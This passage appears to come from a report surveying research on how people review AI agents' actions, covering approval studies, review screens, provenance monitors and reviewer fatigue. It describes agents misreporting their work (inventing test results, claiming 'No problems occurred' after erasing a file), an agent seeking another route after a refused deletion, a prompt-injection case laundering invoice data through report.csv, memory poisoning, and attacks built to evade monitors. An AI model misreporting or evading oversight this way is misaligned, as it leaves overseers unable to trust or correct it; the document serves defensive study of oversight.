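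That is more than four times the rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who had more technical knowledge. Each request described the action in plain words, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and participants knew the day's goals. Unwanted actions were also common, and the exercise took about 11 minutes. The result may understate participants' judgment, because most let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Excluding that action, they blocked 68 per cent.

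However, Yan's results don't show that fewer requests lead to better decisions. A second group set standing rules in advance, and their average number of requests fell from 18 to 10.9. They approved 67 per cent of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that approved everything individually. The comparison isn't fully random, because each person's rules determined which requests they saw and Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with standing rules. Even so, it is a reason not to judge a review process only by how seldom it interrupts people.

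In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues tested people on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, confusing questions and false claims of urgency. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent in eight others by watching recordings that they could pause or skip. On average across the 16 designs, participants avoided the manipulation 72 per cent of the time alone and 85 per cent of the time as supervisors. According to the paper's text, supervision helped with 14 designs, but the paper's table shows 10 improvements, four ties and two declines.

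Much of this success came from the agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user at the other five. On those five, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for people working alone. So supervision helped when the agent needed a person, but supervisors still failed to avoid the manipulation almost half the time. About a dozen people supervised each task, so all these rates are rough.

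Supervisors were also less aware of the manipulation than people working alone. They tended to look only at what the agent had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." They often avoided the manipulation by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, without working out what was wrong with the page. This protects the user only from attacks that make the agent behave strangely.

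The best result comes from a different kind of review, in which people check an agent's notes before it goes into use. *VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft agent that writes down lessons from earlier tasks and uses them later. Reviewers delete or correct the bad notes. When the researchers tried to plant 60 harmful instructions in the notes, automatic checks stopped 47, and human reviewers found and removed the remaining 13.

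Those entries were fairly easy to recognise once somebody read them. One told the agent never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files. The reviewers were looking specifically for errors and could check the notes before any took effect. Good review can also be quick. In a separate test, experienced reviewers needed about 8 seconds per entry when software highlighted the doubtful phrases.

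The reviewers caught all thirteen, but the sample is so small that their true miss rate could be as high as about 21 per cent. The paper does not report how often they raised false alarms. The researchers also warn that an agent in continuous use could produce thousands of entries a day, far more than people could check.

### What separates good detection from poor

| Study | What people were doing | How common the danger was | Could they see it in front of them? | Caught |
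|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approving commands during coding | One request per session | Yes, if they read the command | 13.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Using an agent to finish a task | In every task | In some tasks | 8.6–25.0% (noticed) |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Deciding whether code was finished | Hidden defects in two of six tasks | Only by reading the code closely or running the right test | 39% |
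| Yan | Approving each action | 7 of 18 actions | Yes, in plain words | 59.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Checking notes for errors | Not reported | Yes, in plain words | 13 of 13 |

Frequency can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues' agents were compromised in every task, yet only a quarter of their users noticed anything, even with the interrupting alert. Those users were trying to finish a job and had no separate time to judge the agent's work. The reviewers of the agent's notes, by contrast, only had to look for errors.

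Visible danger isn't enough either. Anthropic's testers had it on the screen, but they had to recognise it in a command, in the middle of other work, after a series of harmless requests. Yan's participants, by contrast, read a sentence that said what would happen and to whom. The five studies most likely mean that people need to see the consequence clearly and have a reason to look for it at that moment.

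That is an inference from studies that differ in many ways. The evidence is firmer for two narrower points. Li and colleagues assigned the warnings at random, so the gain from interrupting people is probably real, though most of them still noticed nothing. The mammogram study used the same images at both frequencies, so rarity is a likely cause of the extra misses. The evidence on expertise is mixed. Programming skill helped people find hidden defects, but technical professionals were no better at noticing a compromised agent.

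The accounts employee with the email assistant has some of these advantages. She knows she never asked for the payroll file, and its name would appear in the approval window. But she is trying to clear her inbox, she approves forty messages a day, and she may go years without seeing a malicious one. Nobody has measured how often people in her position catch such messages.

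## What reviewers need to see, and what review costs

The accounts employee could stop the payroll leak by reading the approval window, because it would show the file's name. But the hijacked assistant could first copy the salaries into a new file called report.csv, then ask to send that file to the company's auditor. The employee writes to the auditor every month, so nothing in the window would look wrong to her.

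### A permitted step in a forbidden task

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for cases like this. In their example, a user tells an agent to check supplier invoices and give the company's outside auditor only the totals. An injection in a vendor's note causes the agent to put the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then requests approval to email that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, yet sending the file would break the user's rule.

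A violation is *cumulative* if a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the agent's request with earlier steps. A *local* violation, such as a payment to a banned recipient, is visible in the request itself. A full log of the agent's work contains the earlier steps, but the reviewer has to find the two or three entries that matter and work out how they fit together.

Their screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, does that work for the reviewer. It follows four principles:

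1. Repeat the user's original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory.
2. Show the exact action that will run, including the tool, file and recipient, and check again if any of these changes after approval.
3. Put the combined effect of the request and the relevant earlier steps into one statement.
4. Link that statement to the recorded steps behind it, and show any gaps in the evidence as gaps.

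For the invoices, the screen shows that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that approving the request would send it to the auditor. It doesn't label the request a violation. The reviewer compares the effect with the restriction and decides whether to approve it.

### The experiment with four screens

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), six of them about requests that broke the user's rules. The first screen had only a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call, and the third added the user's restriction and a full log in time order. The fourth, the ledger, arranged the same facts as the third around the consequence.

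| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

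Between the first screen and the last, the approval rate fell by 31 percentage points for unsafe requests and by 6 for harmless ones, so volunteers with the later screens weren't simply rejecting more of everything.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of rearranging it is less certain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the researchers estimate that the consequence display cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95 per cent interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the display may have had no effect. With only 20 people per screen, the experiment was unlikely to settle the question. There is slightly stronger evidence that the display saves time, about 5 seconds per decision compared with the log.

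The display did not help volunteers catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the display, the same number as with the log. One statement may be too short to explain a long chain, and an attacker could exploit this by having the agent pass the data through several files.

### A record the agent can't write

An injection that makes an agent copy raw rows into a file can also make the agent describe the file as summary totals. Separate software therefore writes the ledger, recording each tool call with its details and effects. The ledger uses none of the agent's own descriptions, and the agent can't edit it.

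Agents also misreport their work when nobody is attacking them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used a web-browsing agent to order pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser had added only two.

The study of file damage, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, contains worse cases. In the reports of actual or demonstrated harm that describe the agent's reaction, 68 per cent of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11 per cent gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. One agent claimed "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Because these figures come from reports of harm, they don't show how often agents misreport in general, but they do cover the situations in which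 a reviewer most needs an accurate record.

To connect report.csv with the invoices, the ledger's software tracks where each file came from. If an agent writes a file *z* after reading the inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the record *L*(*z*) of its sources includes the sources of every input:

*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

Renaming or copying the file therefore doesn't hide its origin. But a file of totals also comes from the raw rows, so the software has to record both the data that went into the file and the operation that produced it.

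Hossain and colleagues tested this monitoring software separately, without human reviewers. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. It raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless requests. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. The count fell from 69 to 60 under attacks designed to evade the software, and to 51 when the record had gaps.

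The monitor can also block actions by itself. With one small model, unsafe actions took effect in 52 of 120 attacked runs without blocking and in 6 with blocking. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved 24.2 per cent of unsafe requests, so blocking looks safer than asking a person, although the two tests used different cases. The researchers suggest that software should decide the clear cases and send those with missing evidence to a person.

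People who trust the record may believe a summary that is wrong. The volunteers saw only correct statements, and Hossain and colleagues want a further study with deliberately wrong ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found reason for concern when they built a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy was not meaningfully better, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the agent than with the older screen.

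An earlier test in the same project, also with 12 people, compared three ways to summarise an agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a list of what the task required. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Reviewers therefore probably need to see the result and the user's requirements more than an account of the method.

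### Commands that hide their effects

An approval prompt can be accurate and still give the reviewer very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found this problem in 31 of the reports it examined. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. A command that builds a program can run a malicious component that reads the user's login keys. Rewording the prompt can't solve this, because the software requesting approval often can't determine what a command will do until it runs.

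The file system YoloFS lets an AI agent's commands run but keeps the resulting file changes in a holding area until the user accepts them. It shows the user which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file, and the prompt names the file instead of the command.

Agents that could inspect the effects of their own commands noticed and reversed hidden damage in eight of 11 tests. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task, leaving the user to reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and asked the user fewer questions. The method covers only files, so an email needs either a different kind of hold, such as a delay at the company's mail server, or a prediction of its effect like the one in the ledger.

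*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends that approval requests make clearer what an action's consequences are and whether it can be undone, and that people be able to choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. That choice matters because an agent can often get the same result another way. If a user refuses one command to delete a file, the agent may try another that also deletes it.

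### Whether agents weaken the people who oversee them

Better review screens help only if the reviewer can still judge the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of agents erodes this ability. Reviewers need to pay attention, know the work and follow what the system is doing. People keep these abilities by doing the work themselves, and they lose that practice when an agent does it for them. An accounts employee who no longer answers suppliers may forget what each one usually asks for, and so miss an unusual request.

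The argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over in the rare, unfamiliar cases the machine can't handle.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approval as a sign of success when they train and evaluate agents, and tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If training rewards agents for those approvals, later agents will produce more such summaries, and reviewers will have less reason to look closely.

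The evidence for this argument is uneven, and the feedback loop is still a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on loss of skill among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, and on reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people were using AI for their own work, not approving an agent's actions. The paper also cites experienced developers who oversaw coding agents and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. That assumption is risky, but it doesn't show that their skills had declined. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment did get worse during a session, but rest might reverse that, while lost expertise takes longer to rebuild.

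One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and relies on the person to authorise them while the work continues. This explains why adapting would be harder, but doesn't show that people couldn't do it. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that evaluating an explanation requires the same abilities that have weakened, and that a reviewer may trust the agent more just because it gave one. The false confidence in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study supports that concern.

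A company could test the central claim on its own staff by having half of its reviewers do some of the underlying work by hand every week, then comparing how well the two groups detect planted dangers after six months.

### Remedies, tested and borrowed

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, and most of the evidence for them comes from other kinds of work.

| Remedy | Where the evidence comes from | Evidence from people using or reviewing agents |
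|---|---|---|
| Planting known errors to see who catches them | X-ray screening of baggage | Anthropic's experiment measured detection this way but didn't test whether it improves |
| Rotating reviewers between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted work | Monitoring of automated systems | None cited |
| Breaks and shifts | Research on sustained attention, and rest rules for aircrew | None cited |
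| Pauses, questions and interruptions | AI-assisted decisions and writing | Interrupting alerts raised the share of people who noticed something wrong |
| Training | Research on critical thinking and automation | Self-reported caution after simulated attacks |

Planted errors can be used to measure a reviewer's miss rate, because real attacks are too rare for this. They also make errors more common among the items reviewed, which should help if reviewers behave like the radiologists who missed more cancers when cancer was uncommon. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed tests should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But measuring the miss rate is slow. A reviewer who gets two planted errors a week and misses 24 of 100 in a year could have a true miss rate between about 17 and 33 per cent. That is enough to identify a very poor reviewer, but not to notice a bad week. The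 software must also ensure that approving a planted error has no real effect.

The researchers warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. A company that records how long each decision takes may later use the data to judge performance. Staff could then wait a few seconds before clicking, which would improve the figures without improving the reviews.

Making reviewers pause to answer a question works better with some questions than others. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and added no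 mental load. Combining the two questions may have been useless or even harmful. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company that asked its staff to choose between them might pick the wrong one.

Nobody in that study had to approve an action, so its result may not apply to reviewers who do. But a question about assumptions fits the invoice case well, because the reviewer wrongly assumes that report.csv contains only totals.

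Pauses can also be too long or too frequent. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) summarises earlier work on chatbots in which too little friction left people skimming and too much became a burden.

Li and colleagues recommend training people with simulated attacks, in which they can safely make mistakes. More than 90 per cent of the participants who noticed an attack after a repeated reminder or an interrupting alert said they would be more cautious in future. But these participants were a minority, and the study didn't test whether they did better later.

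Mitchell and colleagues also want companies to stop rewarding reviewers for volume and to prevent anyone who benefits from an approval from granting it. These changes need no new software, but they make review slower and more expensive.

### Delay, wages and refused work

A decision that takes a reviewer half a minute can delay an agent for much longer. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. If a task needs ten approvals and the user takes 15 minutes to respond to each, the task takes two and a half hours longer, although the decisions take about five minutes in total.

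Anthropic reports that, at team and enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). This may overstate the effect of removing the approvals, because the mode was not randomly assigned and the most active programmers may have been the keenest to adopt it. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

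Better screens cost more to use. The table shows what a company would pay for each additional unsafe action its reviewers stop if it replaces the short description with the consequence display. It assumes the reviewers perform like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, and uses the earlier prices of 30p for a 33-second review and £20 for a wrongly blocked action.

| Share of requests that are unsafe | Extra review time | Extra harmless requests refused | Total cost |
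|---|---|---|---|
| One in 50 | 46 minutes | 9 | About £210 |
| One in 10,000 | 152 hours | 1,900 | About £43,000 |

If a leak costs £10,000, the better screen is well worth the money in the first case but not in the second. The company would therefore have to use software to select which requests people see. The real costs could be higher, since people tend to miss more dangers when dangers are rare.

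Missing evidence can also cause software to refuse work. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the monitor's record and had the software block everything it couldn't assess, agents completed only 76.7 per cent of harmless tasks. Sending the uncertain cases to a person would allow some of that work to proceed, but would require more reviews.

### Distress and loss of privacy

Staff who review attempted jailbreaks may have to read threats, descriptions of abuse or encouragement to suicide. Similar work has harmed people before. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators in the United States who said the job had damaged their mental health. An operator can reduce the harm by having software block obvious cases before anyone reads them and by limiting the time each person spends reviewing the rest. Rotation and breaks may be worthwhile for this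 reason alone, even if they don't improve detection.

Review also exposes users' private data to strangers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to report that people were reading ChatGPT users' conversations, some of which contained sensitive personal information. *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) adds that contractors receive anonymised conversations, but that OpenAI acknowledges some sensitive information may remain visible. Fortune (2025) reported that contractors for Meta had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses in conversations with Meta's chatbots.

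Both companies had people read the conversations to improve their models, not to stop dangerous outputs. A safety reviewer would see the same kind of material, but it would be harder to anonymise, because the reviewer can't decide whether a salary table may go to a particular person without knowing who that person is. Removing names also doesn't always hide an identity, since a colleague might recognise someone from the details of an illness and a dispute at work.

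Companies can also limit whose conversations they use. Anthropic, for example, compared flagged sessions only from accounts that had opted in. Opt-in consent is less suitable for catching misuse, because an attacker would decline. Hiring contractors doesn't remove the duty to inform users. Constantin (2026) writes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, published by The Next Web, that in 2025 the EU's top court placed that duty on the company that collects the data.

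Review compromises privacy least when the reviewer is the user, who can usually open the files anyway. When someone else has to review the output, a consequence display can reduce how much private data they see. For example, a reviewer can reject the invoice email after learning that the attachment contains raw rows, without reading any of them. The underlying record can also leave out the rows and keep only the file's origin and the operation that produced it, which avoids storing another copy of the data that someone could steal.
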